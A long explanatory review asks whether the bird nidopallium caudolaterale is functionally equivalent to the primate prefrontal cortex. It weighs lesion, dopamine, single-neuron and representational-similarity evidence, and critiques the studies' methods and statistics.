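Matching lesion effects may not show that two structures are functionally equivalent. Suppose engineers built a second chip to a different design and found a transistor in it that only Donkey Kong needed. The two transistors would have matching lesion effects, but they might do entirely different things. Similarly, two brain areas might both be necessary for delayed alternation but contribute to it in different ways.

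The analogy has limits. Lesions in animals remove large pieces of tissue, which are more likely than single transistors to correspond to a meaningful unit. Jonas and Kording accept that removing a whole graphics chip might show roughly what it is for. Unlike the simulated chip, brains can reorganize after damage. Researchers have also tested the effects of NCL lesions on several tasks, and the resulting pattern of deficits and spared abilities is harder to match by accident than a single deficit.

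Jonas and Kording argue that lesions would be more informative if the chip could be made to repeat one operation, such as the same piece of arithmetic, because a failure would then point to that operation. The matching experiment with AP5 is a step in this direction, because its two versions differed mainly in whether the bird had to remember the colour. Its results also changed the description of the deficit from memory loss to difficulty selecting responses. A living animal probably cannot perform one operation in isolation, since even a simple task requires it to see, attend, choose and move.

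## Neuromodulatory chemistry as a criterion

Lesions show that a pigeon needs its NCL for certain tasks, but they reveal little about what its neurons do. Its chemistry can reveal more, and much of the chemical case for comparing the NCL with the PFC concerns dopamine. Dopamine is a neuromodulator, so it adjusts how neurons respond to other inputs and mostly doesn't carry detailed information itself, such as the colour of a key. By the chemical criterion, two areas are more likely to be functionally equivalent if they receive the same neuromodulators, have similar receptors for them and respond to them in similar ways.

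### What dopamine does in the PFC

If something interrupts the firing of prefrontal neurons during a delay, the animal is likely to make a mistake. Midbrain neurons supply the prefrontal cortex with dopamine, which helps sustain this firing, mainly by binding to D1 receptors.

According to Güntürkün's review, activating D1 receptors strengthens a sodium current that excites the neuron and weakens a potassium current that would quieten it, so an active neuron is easier to keep active. Dopamine may also weaken inputs at the far ends of the neuron's branches, some of which could interfere with the memory. It strengthens both the excitatory currents through NMDA receptors and the inhibitory currents through GABA-A receptors. In computer models that combine these effects, active neurons stay active, quiet neurons stay quiet and background firing falls. Dopamine therefore helps the network hold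 on to whatever it is already representing, but doesn't determine the content.

Prefrontal neurons respond best to a middle concentration of dopamine and less well to higher or lower ones, a pattern known as an inverted U. Mammals perform poorly on delay tasks if their prefrontal cortex is short of dopamine or if a drug blocks its D1 receptors.

Dopamine acts slowly in the PFC. Midbrain dopamine neurons fire a short burst at the start of a memory task, but the dopamine level in the PFC rises gradually and stays high for longer. The PFC clears dopamine from the fluid between cells more slowly than the striatum does, so dopamine can spread to distant receptors. This spread, called volume transmission, suits a signal that has to last for the task's whole delay.

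### The same effects in the NCL

The closest single-cell match comes from chick neurons that Güntürkün's group recorded outside the living brain. Dopamine made active NCL neurons fire faster but had almost no effect on neurons at rest. It acted through D1 receptors and worked best at a middle concentration. At the time of the 2005 review, nobody knew in detail which ionic currents were responsible in birds, so the match covered the effect on firing but not yet the full mechanism.

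To test whether this matters for memory, Güntürkün and Durstewitz trained pigeons in a labyrinth of 16 chambers, each with a cup. White cups held a few grains at the start of each session, and red cups were always empty. The pigeons had to learn once that red cups were worthless and keep track of which white cups they had already emptied that day. When the researchers slowly infused the NCL with SCH23390, a drug that blocks D1 receptors, the birds returned to emptied white cups much more often but still largely remembered that red cups were worthless.

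The deficit was selective, because both kinds of memory required the same senses and movements. But keeping track of the white cups may be the harder task.

Researchers have also measured dopamine in the NCL of pigeons by collecting fluid through a fine probe during matching tasks with and without a delay. Dopamine rose only in the task with the delay, and differences in movement or reward did not explain the rise. Similarly, prefrontal dopamine in monkeys rises mainly during delayed alternation and not during a comparable visual task. But each pigeon sample covered 20 minutes and many trials, so the result does not show whether dopamine rose during the delay itself. Later work found that serotonin in the NCL also increased during a working memory task, so dopamine may not be the only neuromodulator involved.

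The pigeon NCL also seems to use volume transmission. The ratio of two dopamine breakdown products is higher there than in the pigeon striatum, which suggests that released dopamine stays outside the cells longer. The PFC and the striatum differ in the same way in mammals.

### Mapping the NCL by its dopamine

Stains for cell bodies show almost uniform tissue across the rear of the nidopallium, which makes the borders of the NCL hard to see. Researchers had treated a dense dopamine supply as a defining feature of the PFC in mammals. Divac, Mogensen and Björklund applied the same marker to pigeons in 1985, and later anatomists used it to draw the NCL's borders.

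Anatomists define the NCL partly by its dense dopamine supply, so that supply is not independent evidence of equivalence. An area identified by dopamine could still have lacked the connections, lesion effects and neural activity expected of an equivalent, but in pigeons the NCL has all three.

The marker is harder to apply to other birds. For *A comparative analysis of the dopaminergic innervation of the executive caudal nidopallium* (2020), von Eugen, Tabrik and colleagues stained the brains of two pigeons, six chickens, five zebra finches and four carrion crows for tyrosine hydroxylase, an enzyme that neurons need to make dopamine. A computer program counted the stained fibres in small squares across each slice. They looked for the part of the rear nidopallium with the most fibres and for "baskets", in which fibres coil several times around a single cell body. As a check, they also stained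 the tract of insulated fibres that connects the NCL with the arcopallium.

In pigeons, the method identified the known NCL, a crescent near the upper outer edge of the nidopallium. Chickens had a similar crescent and a second dopamine-rich area called the island fields. Zebra finches and crows had four dopamine-rich areas spread across the whole rear of the forebrain. Von Eugen and colleagues proposed that at least three of these make up the NCL, including the caudomedial nidopallium (NCM), known mainly as a higher auditory area.

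This proposal has two difficulties. In crows, the stained tract seemed to reach only the dorsal area, whereas most recordings of crow neurons that behave like prefrontal neurons come from the ventral one. The stain may have missed some fibres, though, since tracing studies in zebra finches do connect the ventral area with the arcopallium. Counting the NCM as part of the NCL also weakens the comparison with the PFC, because dopamine in the NCM of female zebra finches affects their preference for particular songs, which is quite different from working memory.

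Albayrak, Gencturk and colleagues (2026), in *Dopaminergic Innervation of the Nidopallium Caudolaterale in the Japanese Quail*, found a pattern closer to the chicken's. Stained fibres covered about 56% of the sampled area in the quail NCL, 37% in the mesopallium, 30% in the hyperpallium, 27% in the island fields and 17% in an auditory region. The quail NCM, unlike that of songbirds, had almost no stained fibres.

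The quail NCL probably has the densest supply, but its difference from the mesopallium was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). The measurements came from 63 small squares in only two brains, and the analysis seems to have treated the squares as independent, which would make its p-values too low.

### Which cells the dopamine reaches

Tyrosine hydroxylase is also present in fibres that release noradrenaline, so Albayrak and colleagues used a second stain that marks only those fibres. It did not show the baskets, which means they are probably dopaminergic.

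They then stained for proteins typical of different kinds of neuron. The cells inside the baskets carried a marker of excitatory neurons. None of the four inhibitory markers appeared inside a basket, although a few inhibitory neurons seemed to touch single fibres. The microscope images show contact between cells but do not prove that the cells communicate there.

The chick recordings suggest that dopamine in the NCL mainly affects excitatory neurons, since it did not speed up the firing of neurons that were probably inhibitory. In the PFC, by contrast, some inhibitory neurons are major targets of dopamine and help to produce rhythmic activity. Dopamine may therefore affect excitatory neurons similarly in both areas but have less effect on inhibition in the NCL. If so, the two areas could stabilize a memory in somewhat different ways.

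### Which receptors match

Herold, Palomero-Gallagher and colleagues (2011), in *The receptor architecture of the pigeons’ nidopallium caudolaterale*, compared the NCL with two areas of the rat frontal cortex and with area 10, at the front of the human prefrontal cortex. They measured 11 kinds of receptor in six pigeons, eight rats and two human donors. They soaked thin slices of brain in radioactive substances that each bind to one kind of receptor, then placed the slices against film, which turned darker where the tissue contained more receptors.

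| Receptor | Responds to | Pigeon NCL compared with the mammalian areas |
|---|---|---|
| D1-like | Dopamine | Same density in all three species, and very low |
| GABA-A | GABA | Same density |
| M2 | Acetylcholine | Same density |
| Nicotinic | Acetylcholine | Same density |
| 5-HT1A | Serotonin | Similar to humans, higher than rats |
| Kainate | Glutamate | Similar to humans, higher than rats |
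| AMPA and NMDA | Glutamate | Higher in pigeons |
| M1 relative to M2 | Acetylcholine | M2 is commoner in pigeons, M1 in rats and humans |
| Alpha-1 relative to alpha-2 | Noradrenaline | Alpha-2 is commoner in pigeons, alpha-1 in rats and humans |

Herold and colleagues concluded that the dopamine and GABA systems are highly conserved, and that birds and mammals may have evolved similar receptor patterns because they faced similar demands. A low density of D1-like receptors also fits volume transmission, in which a small amount of dopamine acts diffusely on many cells.

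The matches are weaker than they look. The statistical tests compared pigeon areas with one another, not with mammalian areas, so "same" means only that the team saw no clear difference. The team also used different radioactive substances to measure nicotinic receptors in pigeons and in mammals. More importantly, it measured no visual or auditory cortex. If GABA-A receptors are about as common throughout the neocortex, finding the same density in the NCL doesn't link it to the PFC in particular. The NCL's overall receptor profile also had much the same shape as those of its neighbours and differed mainly in size.

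The mismatches are also hard to interpret. M2 and alpha-2 receptors tend to have inhibitory effects, and Herold and colleagues suggest that the extra inhibition might offset the NCL's stronger response to glutamate. This is speculative, but if true, two areas could reach a similar balance of excitation and inhibition with different receptors. But drugs that activate alpha-2 receptors can improve performance on tasks that depend on the PFC, so a reversed ratio might affect the role for which the two areas are being compared. The survey cannot settle this because it measured the number of receptors, not their effects.

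### An old and widely shared chemistry

Dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline are monoamines, a family of signalling chemicals. In *The monoaminergic system is a bilaterian innovation*, Goulty and colleagues (2023) compared genes across many animals to find out when the monoamine system arose. They concluded that most of the genes for making, controlling and detecting monoamines originated in the lineage leading to the bilaterians, the group that includes vertebrates, insects and octopuses.

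The main objection to using chemistry as a criterion is that if nearly all bilaterians inherited dopamine and serotonin, finding the same chemical in two brain areas may show only that both animals are bilaterians.

The objection also applies within vertebrates. Albayrak and colleagues cite a study of the Nile crocodile that found a fairly dense supply of the same fibres, including some baskets, in part of the DVR and proposed that this part was a primitive version of the NCL. Crocodilians are the closest living relatives of birds, so their common ancestor may already have had this supply. If so, the dopamine fibres are older than the bird abilities that researchers compare with those of primates.

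### Serotonin in octopuses

An experiment on octopuses shows that a shared chemical can be weak evidence of functional equivalence. MDMA (ecstasy) increases serotonin signalling in people and makes them more sociable. Edsinger and Dölen (2018), in *A Conserved Role for Serotonergic Neurotransmission in Mediating Social Behavior in Octopus*, gave it to California two-spot octopuses, which are mostly solitary. Each octopus started in the middle of a three-chambered tank. One side chamber held an object and the other a familiar male octopus, both inside perforated containers. After bathing in MDMA, the octopuses spent more time on the side with the male. The researchers also found that the part of the serotonin transporter that binds MDMA is conserved in the octopus genome.

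Only four octopuses took the drug. A commentary published under the same title reports that every animal had a drug-free baseline trial first. The octopuses may therefore have approached the male partly because they were more used to the tank by the second trial. Separating the effect of familiarity from that of the drug would require a group that went through both trials without MDMA.

Even a much larger experiment of this kind could not establish that two brain structures are functionally equivalent. The drug reached the whole animal, so the result doesn't identify the part of the brain responsible. At most, such an experiment would show that serotonin influences social behaviour in both octopuses and humans, which could be true even if no structure in the octopus brain played the role of any structure in ours.

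### Reward and punishment in insects

The same chemical can carry opposite signals in insects and mammals. Fruit flies can learn to associate a smell with either sugar or an electric shock. In *Dopamine and octopamine differentiate between aversive and appetitive olfactory memories in Drosophila*, Schwaerzel and colleagues (2003) studied flies that could not make octopamine, a close chemical relative of noradrenaline. These flies learned to associate smells with shocks but not with sugar. Other flies, in which the team blocked the output of a set of dopamine neurons, learned about sugar but not shocks. Octopamine seemed to signal reward and dopamine punishment, whereas researchers working on mammals mostly associated dopamine with reward.

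The experiment was a double dissociation, but the conclusion about dopamine was too general. Two 2012 papers showed that flies also have dopamine neurons that signal reward. Liu and colleagues, in *A subset of dopamine neurons signals reward for odour memory in Drosophila*, identified a group of these neurons that the earlier method had largely missed. Burke and colleagues, in *Layered reward signalling through octopamine and dopamine in Drosophila*, found that octopamine supported only short-term reward memories and needed dopamine neurons to do so.

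Dopamine neurons that carry opposite signals send their fibres to different parts of the fly's mushroom bodies. To interpret the dopamine in an area, researchers need to know which neurons supply it, when they fire and what their targets do. The same applies to the central complex, where dopamine is part of the case for comparing it with the basal ganglia.

### When chemistry is strong evidence

A defender of the criterion can accept that dopamine is ancient, because the argument depends on where the fibres go, which receptors they reach and how they change the circuit, not on dopamine's mere presence. Inheritance explains why birds and mammals both have D1 receptors, but it doesn't by itself explain why dopamine fibres are dense in the NCL and absent from Field L, the auditory input area in the same part of the forebrain.

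This reply is sound, but fibre density alone can't support it. In all four species that von Eugen and colleagues examined, the striatum and the dorsal arcopallium had even more dopamine fibres than the NCL, and nobody calls either one the equivalent of the PFC. The striatum clears dopamine faster than the NCL, so the two areas use it differently. Measuring clearance is therefore more useful than counting fibres.

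The effect of dopamine on single neurons is stronger evidence, especially because the chick results match those from the PFC in several details, including the inverted U and the dependence on earlier activity. But these are still facts about activity in Love's sense, and neurons elsewhere might respond the same way. The labyrinth experiment links the chemistry to a role, because the drug acted on one kind of receptor within the NCL and mainly disrupted the memory that the bird had to keep updating.

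Blocking D1 receptors in the mesopallium, which also has a substantial dopamine supply, would test the case further. If this impaired the same memory as much as the NCL infusion did, the result would point to a general effect of dopamine on the bird pallium. If only the NCL infusion impaired it, the chemistry would help to identify the NCL in particular as the functional equivalent.

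## Response properties of neurons as a criterion

Dopamine affects how strongly NCL neurons fire but doesn't determine what they respond to. To find that out, researchers record from single neurons while a bird does a task, then compare the results with recordings from the PFC of monkeys. By this criterion, two areas are more likely to be functionally equivalent if their neurons respond to the same things in similar ways.

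### Recording from single neurons

While the bird is anaesthetised, a researcher lowers wires thinner than a human hair into its brain and fixes them to the skull on a small movable drive. Once the bird has recovered, it works on its task while the wires pick up a brief voltage pulse each time a nearby neuron fires. Neurons near the same wire produce pulses of different shapes, so researchers can tell the neurons apart.

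A neuron is usually said to "code" for something if its firing rate varies reliably with that thing. For example, a neuron codes for number if its average rate differs between trials with three dots and trials with four by more than chance would produce. Researchers also calculate the percentage of the variation in firing that the number of dots explains, which they call the neuron's information about number. Both measures are correlations, so they show that an experimenter could estimate the number from the neuron's firing, but not that the rest of the brain does so.

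In memory experiments, a neuron may fire faster during the delay than at rest whatever the animal has to remember, or its rate during the delay may depend on the item. Only the second kind of neuron could provide the information a bird needs to choose the correct key.

### Activity during a delay

In 1971 two teams found neurons in the monkey PFC that kept firing through the delays in memory tasks.

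In *Neural Correlates of Executive Control in the Avian Brain*, Rose and Colombo (2005) looked for similar activity in five homing pigeons. Each bird saw one of two stimuli, followed by a 2-second cue. One cue meant that a memory test would follow a 3-second delay, and the other meant that the trial would end without a test.

Of 124 NCL neurons, 83 changed their firing rate during the delay, with 61 increasing it and 22 decreasing it. Many did so after both stimuli, giving 136 cases. In 120 of these, the change appeared only after the "remember" cue. On a few trials the researchers tested the birds despite the "forget" cue, and the birds chose correctly 43.8% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 78.5% after the "remember" cue.

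The neurons might have tracked expected reward, since the "forget" cue also meant that no food was coming, or attention to the place where the test stimuli would appear. Rose and Colombo call these interpretations "equally likely". Dykes, Klarer and colleagues (2018), in *Neurons in the Pigeon Nidopallium Caudolaterale Display Value-Related Activity*, found that NCL firing varies with the size of a reward and how soon it will arrive. But this effect was strongest while the stimulus was visible and weaker during the delay, so value may not fully explain the delay activity.

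Recordings from four carrion crows are better evidence of memory for a particular item. Many NCL neurons responded differently to different pictures and continued to do so after the picture disappeared, and this activity correlated with how well the birds told the pictures apart.

### Rules, numbers and reports

Researchers had already found neurons in the monkey PFC that encode abstract rules, such as "choose the one that matches", which apply to any picture. Veit and Nieder (2013), in *Abstract rule neurons in the endbrain support intelligent behaviour in corvid songbirds*, then recorded from the NCL of crows that had to switch between rules. More neurons encoded the current rule than anything else. Their activity generalized across the pictures and across the senses through which the birds received the rule cue, and it was weaker when the birds made mistakes.

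Number neurons give a similar match. In 2015, Helen Ditz and Andreas Nieder published recordings from two crows that saw one to five dots, waited a second, and then had to respond when a display with the same number appeared. The dots changed in size and arrangement, and control displays had equal total area and density, so the birds could not rely on those cues. Of 501 NCL neurons, 99 were selective for number while the dots were visible and 99 during the delay, with 30 in both groups. Each selective neuron fired most for a preferred number. In *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity in the crow*, 37 of 376 neurons were selective for number during the delay whether the items had appeared together or one after another.

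Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert (2020), in *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird*, had two crows report whether they had seen a faint stimulus. At the faintest levels, the birds reported seeing it on about half the trials. While the stimulus was on the screen, NCL activity mostly followed its intensity, but during the delay many neurons followed the report the bird would later give. This is evidence that the NCL does more than pass on sensory input. In *Consciousness without cortex* (2021), Nieder compares the result with a monkey study in which both seen and unseen stimuli activated visual areas, but only seen ones produced strong, lasting activity in the PFC. The similarity supports a shared role in maintaining what the animal will report, a narrower claim than that crows have conscious experiences.

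### The limits of working memory

In *Working memory capacity of crows and monkeys arises from similar neuronal computations*, Hahn, Balakhonov and colleagues (2021) gave two crows a task designed for monkeys. Two to five coloured squares appeared for 800 milliseconds and returned a second later with one colour changed, and the bird had to peck the changed square. The median score was 96% when the changed square was alone on its side of the screen, 78% with two squares on that side and 58% with three. Adding squares only on the opposite side had little effect. The team estimated the birds' capacity at about four items, similar to that of monkeys.

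The activity of 362 NCL neurons showed the same pattern. Information about a square's colour fell by roughly half when a second square appeared on the same side, but did not fall when squares appeared on the other side. Earlier recordings from the monkey PFC showed the same effect.

The team explained the loss by divisive normalization, in which the combined activity of a pool of neurons scales down each neuron's response. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second for a red square and 10 times for a blue one. If we add a second square that would evoke 10 by itself, and both squares have equal influence, the neuron fires 15 times a second with red and 10 with blue, which halves the difference between the colours.

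To test this, the researchers compared the difference between each neuron's responses to two squares shown separately with the change in its response when the second square was added to the first. If both squares have equal influence, the change should be half the difference, which gives a slope of 0.5. Among neurons that carried colour information with a single square, the slope was 0.47 while the squares were visible and 0.50 during the delay.

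This comparison is more demanding than finding delay activity in both species, because it tests a quantitative prediction from models of mammalian memory. But Hahn and colleagues point out that normalization occurs in animals as distantly related as fruit flies and monkeys, and in sensory as well as cognitive processing, so finding it in the NCL does little to link the NCL with the PFC in particular.

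Most neurons carried colour information only briefly, and different neurons covered different parts of the trial. The team found no neurons with the persistent activity that classic studies reported in the PFC and earlier studies reported in the NCL. Researchers still disagree about how much working memory in mammals depends on such activity.

### Whether the task imposes the code

The crows and monkeys in these comparisons had learned the same or similar tasks through long training. Rose and Colombo's pigeons needed more than 16,000 trials each on average. An animal that can match a stimulus after a delay must keep some information about it, so some neurons in its brain must carry that information. A similar code in two species might therefore reflect the demands of the task and be only weak evidence that the brain areas are functionally equivalent.

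Hahn and colleagues describe evidence that small changes to a task can change what neurons encode. In a similar experiment, monkeys judged whether the colour at one location had changed, and their PFC neurons carried information about location but almost none about colour. *Working memory performance is tied to stimulus complexity* reports a comparable effect in pigeons. With complex pictures, NCL neurons first encoded a mixture of visual features and value, then switched to encoding the bird's upcoming choice. With plain grey pictures, they encoded only the choice from the start.

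However, the task does not determine where in the brain the information will be. Ditz, Kupferman and Nieder (2018), in *Neurons in the Hippocampus of Crows Lack Responses to Non-spatial Abstract Categories*, recorded from the hippocampus of the two crows from the number experiment during the same task and compared the results with the earlier NCL data.

| Neurons whose firing | NCL (501 neurons) | Hippocampus (170 neurons) |
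|---|---|---|
| Changed when the dots appeared | 248 (49.5%) | 41 (24.1%) |
| Changed during the delay | 267 (53.3%) | 46 (27.1%) |
| Depended on number while the dots were visible | 99 (19.8%) | 2 (1.2%) |
| Depended on number during the delay | 99 (19.8%) | 1 (0.6%) |

About a quarter of the hippocampal neurons responded to the dots, and a similar share responded during the delay, but only a few seemed selective for number, no more than expected by chance. Training therefore did not produce number selectivity in every area that the task engaged. The comparison would be more informative with another associative area, since few researchers would have proposed the hippocampus as the bird's equivalent of the PFC.

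The task does not fully determine how neurons encode number. A crow could compare numbers using neurons that fired faster for more dots, but number-tuned neurons in the NCL respond most strongly to a particular number, as those in the monkey PFC do. Nieder's group has also found number-tuned neurons in the NCL of crows that had never learned to discriminate numbers, so the tuning is hard to attribute to training.

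Giving both species the same task remains the best way to compare them, because otherwise a difference between the tasks could be mistaken for a difference between the brains. But using the same task also makes similarities less surprising, so shared features that the task does not require are better evidence of equivalence.

### Similar neurons in several areas

Delay activity also occurs outside the PFC. Rose and Colombo note that in the monkey inferior temporal cortex, a visual area, most delay activity follows only one of the two stimuli in a memory task. In the monkey hippocampus, most of it follows both stimuli, and 53 of the 83 pigeon delay neurons also showed this pattern. Rose and Colombo suggest that the pattern is typical of areas that combine several senses, including the PFC. But on this measure alone, the NCL resembles the hippocampus as much as the PFC.

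The same problem arises within the bird brain. In *Pigeon NCL and NFL neuronal activity represents neural correlates of the sample*, Johnston, Anderson and Colombo (2017) recorded from the NCL and from the nidopallium frontolaterale (NFL), a region nearer the front, while four pigeons remembered a red or green stimulus. Correct choices earned a reward with either colour, so differences in reward could not explain differences in firing. They concluded that activity in both areas was related to the remembered stimulus.

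*Executive Control of Sequence Behavior in Pigeons Involves Two Distinct Brain Regions* describes parallel recordings from the NCL and the NIMl, the area whose silencing also disrupted learned sequences in Helduser and Güntürkün's experiment. Both regions took part in carrying out two behavioural sequences and switching between them. The paper compares this arrangement with the mammalian frontoparietal network. If the comparison is right, some of the PFC's roles may have a counterpart in a group of bird areas that includes the NCL.

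A defender of the equivalence could reply that the argument depends on the whole set of response properties, since many areas may have delay activity but few are likely to also respond to rules and numbers. That is reasonable, but testing it requires recording from several associative areas during all these tasks, preferably in the same birds. Comparing the activity of whole populations of neurons could also help, because two areas can contain the same types of neuron in very different proportions.

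### Which neurons researchers count

Electrodes detect large, active neurons more easily than small or quiet ones, and researchers often exclude neurons that fire too rarely to analyse. Ditz and colleagues, for example, required an average of more than 0.5 spikes per second. Recordings in monkeys have similar biases, which could make the two areas look more alike than they are.

Analysis narrows the sample further. In *Conscious Experience of Stimulus Presence and Absence Is Actively Encoded by Neurons*, Wagener and Nieder reanalysed the faint-stimulus experiment, in which they had recorded 480 neurons without selecting them for involvement in the task. Of these, 262 distinguished clearly visible stimuli from blank trials, and 165 of those did so during the delay. Of those 165 neurons, 47 also followed the bird's report when the stimulus was faint, which is 28% of the delay group but about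 10% of all neurons recorded.

The result is still well above chance, since only about 8 of the 165 should have passed the last test by luck. But the smaller percentage is a better estimate of how much of the NCL does this, and comparisons with the PFC need to use the same denominator.

Using only two birds also limits most of the crow experiments. Recordings from hundreds of neurons give precise estimates for those birds but weaker evidence about crows in general. Hahn and colleagues partly address this by showing that their effects appeared in each bird separately.

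### Coding and use

A neuron can carry information that the brain never uses. Similarly, in a simulated microprocessor, Jonas and Kording found a few transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although the transistors had no direct part in controlling it.

Weaker coding on error trials is some evidence that a code matters for behaviour. Rule coding in Veit and Nieder's crows was weaker when the birds chose wrongly. On error trials in Hahn and colleagues' experiment, NCL neurons carried some colour information while the squares were visible, but no detectable colour information during the delay. These findings show that the signals are related to performance, but not that they cause the choice. Inattention might weaken NCL activity and worsen performance even if another area made the decision. Rose and Colombo similarly acknowledge that the NCL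 activity they recorded might be the effect of control exercised elsewhere.

Lesions and drugs supply the causal evidence that recordings lack, but the two kinds of evidence don't always agree. Recordings show that NCL neurons are active while pigeons remember a stimulus, but the drug that Lissek and Güntürkün infused into the NCL seemed to disrupt the choice of response rather than memory. Silencing the NCL only during the delay, and restoring its activity before the choice, would test whether pigeons need the delay activity to remember the stimulus.

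## Representational similarity analysis across species and networks

No neuron in a crow's NCL corresponds to a particular neuron in a monkey's PFC. Comparisons based on single neurons therefore depend on finding similar kinds of neuron in both areas and deciding how common they are. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this by comparing the activity of whole populations. RSA rates two areas as similar if the stimuli that evoke similar activity in one also evoke similar activity in the other. Researchers use it to compare species and to compare brains with deep neural networks, which are artificial networks that learn by adjusting the connections between many layers of simple units.

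### How the method works

The analysis has four steps:

1. Show the same stimuli to both systems and record the pattern of activity that each stimulus evokes.
2. Within each system, calculate how much the patterns differ for every pair of stimuli. A common measure is 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns.
3. Collect these values in a dissimilarity matrix, a table with one row and one column for each stimulus.
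4. Correlate the two matrices. The result is the RSA score, which is 1 if the matrices agree perfectly.

RSA compares matrices whose rows and columns stand for stimuli, so a matrix from 300 neurons lines up with one from a brain scan. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, point out that comparing the activity directly would require researchers to decide which neuron corresponds to which unit of a network, or which point in one person's brain scan corresponds to which point in another's. Finding these matches is difficult and usually takes a separate experiment.

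The influential 2008 paper *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, by Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, compared human and monkey responses to 92 pictures of human and animal faces and bodies, and natural and artificial objects. According to Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, the human and monkey matrices matched strikingly. In both species, responses differed more between animate and inanimate things than between, for example, human faces and human bodies. The match does not test the method on nonhomologous areas, because humans and monkeys are both primates and their common ancestor may already have had this arrangement.

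### A worked example

Suppose two systems see four pictures, two of animals on green backgrounds and two of objects on grey ones. System A responds to animals, so its responses are 1, 1, 0, 0. System B responds to green and not to animals, but its responses are also 1, 1, 0, 0. The dissimilarity of two pictures is the difference between a system's responses to them.

| Pair of pictures | System A | System B, original backgrounds | System B, changed backgrounds |
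|---|---|---|---|
| Animal 1, animal 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Animal 1, object 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Animal 1, object 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal 2, object 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal 2, object 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Object 1, object 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the original pictures, the matrices correlate at 1, although system A detects animals and system B detects a colour. If the second animal is instead shown on grey and the first object on green, system A's responses stay the same, but system B's become 1, 0, 1, 0. The correlation then falls to -0.5, even though neither system has changed.

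Researchers usually check whether a score could have arisen by chance. *Monkey EEG links neuronal color and motion information across species and scales* describes one test, which randomly reassigns the stimulus labels 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled matrices match as well as the real ones. The four-picture example would fail because 8 of the 24 possible label orders give a perfect match. A high score by chance is much less likely with 92 pictures. But even with a large set, the test would not detect the problem with the backgrounds, because animals and green do occur together in those pictures.

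### Uses in birds and dogs

In *Searching for Face-Category Representation in the Avian Visual Forebrain*, Clark, Porter and Colombo (2019) used similarity matrices to look for a face category in the pigeon visual forebrain. They trained 13 pigeons to peck at one set of ten pictures and ignore another. Each set contained views of one pigeon's face, altered versions of those views (scrambled, with the eyes covered, or redrawn as lines) and two geometric patterns. They then recorded from the entopallium and three visual areas that receive input from it, and analysed about 140 neurons that responded to the pictures.

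If an area represents faces as a category, its responses to different faces should be more similar to one another than to its responses to other pictures. Human and monkey inferior temporal cortex shows this pattern, but none of the four pigeon areas showed it.

This is weak evidence that the areas differ in role from inferior temporal cortex. The pigeons scored 95% on intact faces and 96% on scrambled ones, so they probably solved the task from local details, as Clark and colleagues suggest. The team also calculated a matrix for each neuron separately and averaged the results, whereas the usual method uses the pattern across neurons, which can carry information that no single neuron does. They compared their matrices with published primate ones by eye. The primates had seen different pictures, so the team could not calculate an RSA score between the species.

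Clark and colleagues did not record from the NCL. Comparing it directly with the PFC would require showing both species the same stimuli. The coloured squares that Hahn and colleagues showed to crows would be a good start, because the task they used was designed for monkeys.

*Functionally analogous body- and animacy-responsive areas are present in the dog* applies RSA to brain scans of dogs and people viewing pictures of faces, bodies and inanimate objects. The researchers moved a small imaginary sphere through each brain, 4 mm in radius for dogs and 8 mm for humans, and compared the activity patterns inside it at every position. This let them search for areas that group the pictures similarly without deciding beforehand which areas correspond, which is useful when homology is uncertain.

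### Confounded pictures

Real pictures can have the same flaw as the green backgrounds. Dujmović and colleagues call it a second-order confound. An ordinary confound is a feature that correlates with a category, as green does with animals. A second-order confound also reproduces the pattern of distances between categories. For example, if glossy things in a set of pictures tend to be round, a system that responds to gloss and one that responds to shape will have similar matrices.

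Their simplest case has two systems and two clusters of points on a plane. In one system, the similarity of two points depends on the straight-line distance between them, and in the other on the angle between them as seen from the origin. If the clusters lie around (1, 8) and (8, 1), they are far apart by both measures, and the two systems' similarity matrices correlate strongly. If the clusters lie around (1, 1) and (8, 8), they are far apart in distance but lie in the same direction from the origin, and the correlation is low.

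The team then trained image-recognition networks on pictures in ten categories. One network learned from normal pictures, and others learned from pictures with one added pixel whose position indicated the category. The latter networks came to rely entirely on the pixel and performed at about chance without it. When the team placed the pixels so that the distances between them matched the distances between categories in the normal network's matrix, the RSA score between the normal network and the pixel-trained one came close to the maximum. Other positions gave much lower scores.

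The team then applied the same method to recordings from two macaques that had seen 3,200 pictures in eight categories. They trained a network to recognise the categories from a small white patch. When the patches were suitably placed, the network matched the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex as well as one trained on ordinary photographs did. In both this experiment and the previous one, the researchers had tuned the positions to the matrix they wanted to match, and real pictures are unlikely to have features arranged that way. For the 92 pictures from the human and monkey comparison, they therefore used only the categories' natural hierarchy, placing the pixels for animate things close together and those for faces closer still. A network that relied on one pixel in each picture still matched human inferior temporal cortex as well as a normally trained one.

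One weakness of the experiments is that the monkeys and people never saw the pixels or patches. When the networks saw the same unaltered pictures as the monkeys, those that relied on the patch had low scores, so an ordinary comparison would have exposed them. The results apply to published work only if natural pictures contain confounds that both systems see. Dujmović and colleagues think this likely but acknowledge that they have not shown it for any existing set of pictures.

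### The same function with different matrices

Systems that do the same thing can also have different matrices. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved this for a simple linear network with one hidden layer, the layer between input and output. The network turns an input x into hidden activity W₁x, and then into an output W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of connection strengths. Suppose we multiply W₁ by an invertible matrix Q and W₂ by its inverse. The two changes cancel:

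W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x

The network gives the same output for every input, but its hidden activity is now QW₁x. The distances between activity patterns stay the same if Q only rotates them, but if Q stretches some directions more than others, the distances change, and so does the dissimilarity matrix.

Hidden activity can also include information that doesn't affect the output. For example, suppose two networks process the four pictures with changed backgrounds. One has a single hidden unit, which signals an animal. The other has the same unit and a second one that responds to green three times as strongly as the first responds to an animal, but has no effect on the output. If we measure dissimilarity by squared distance, the networks' matrices have a correlation of about -0.41, even though both networks give the same answers.

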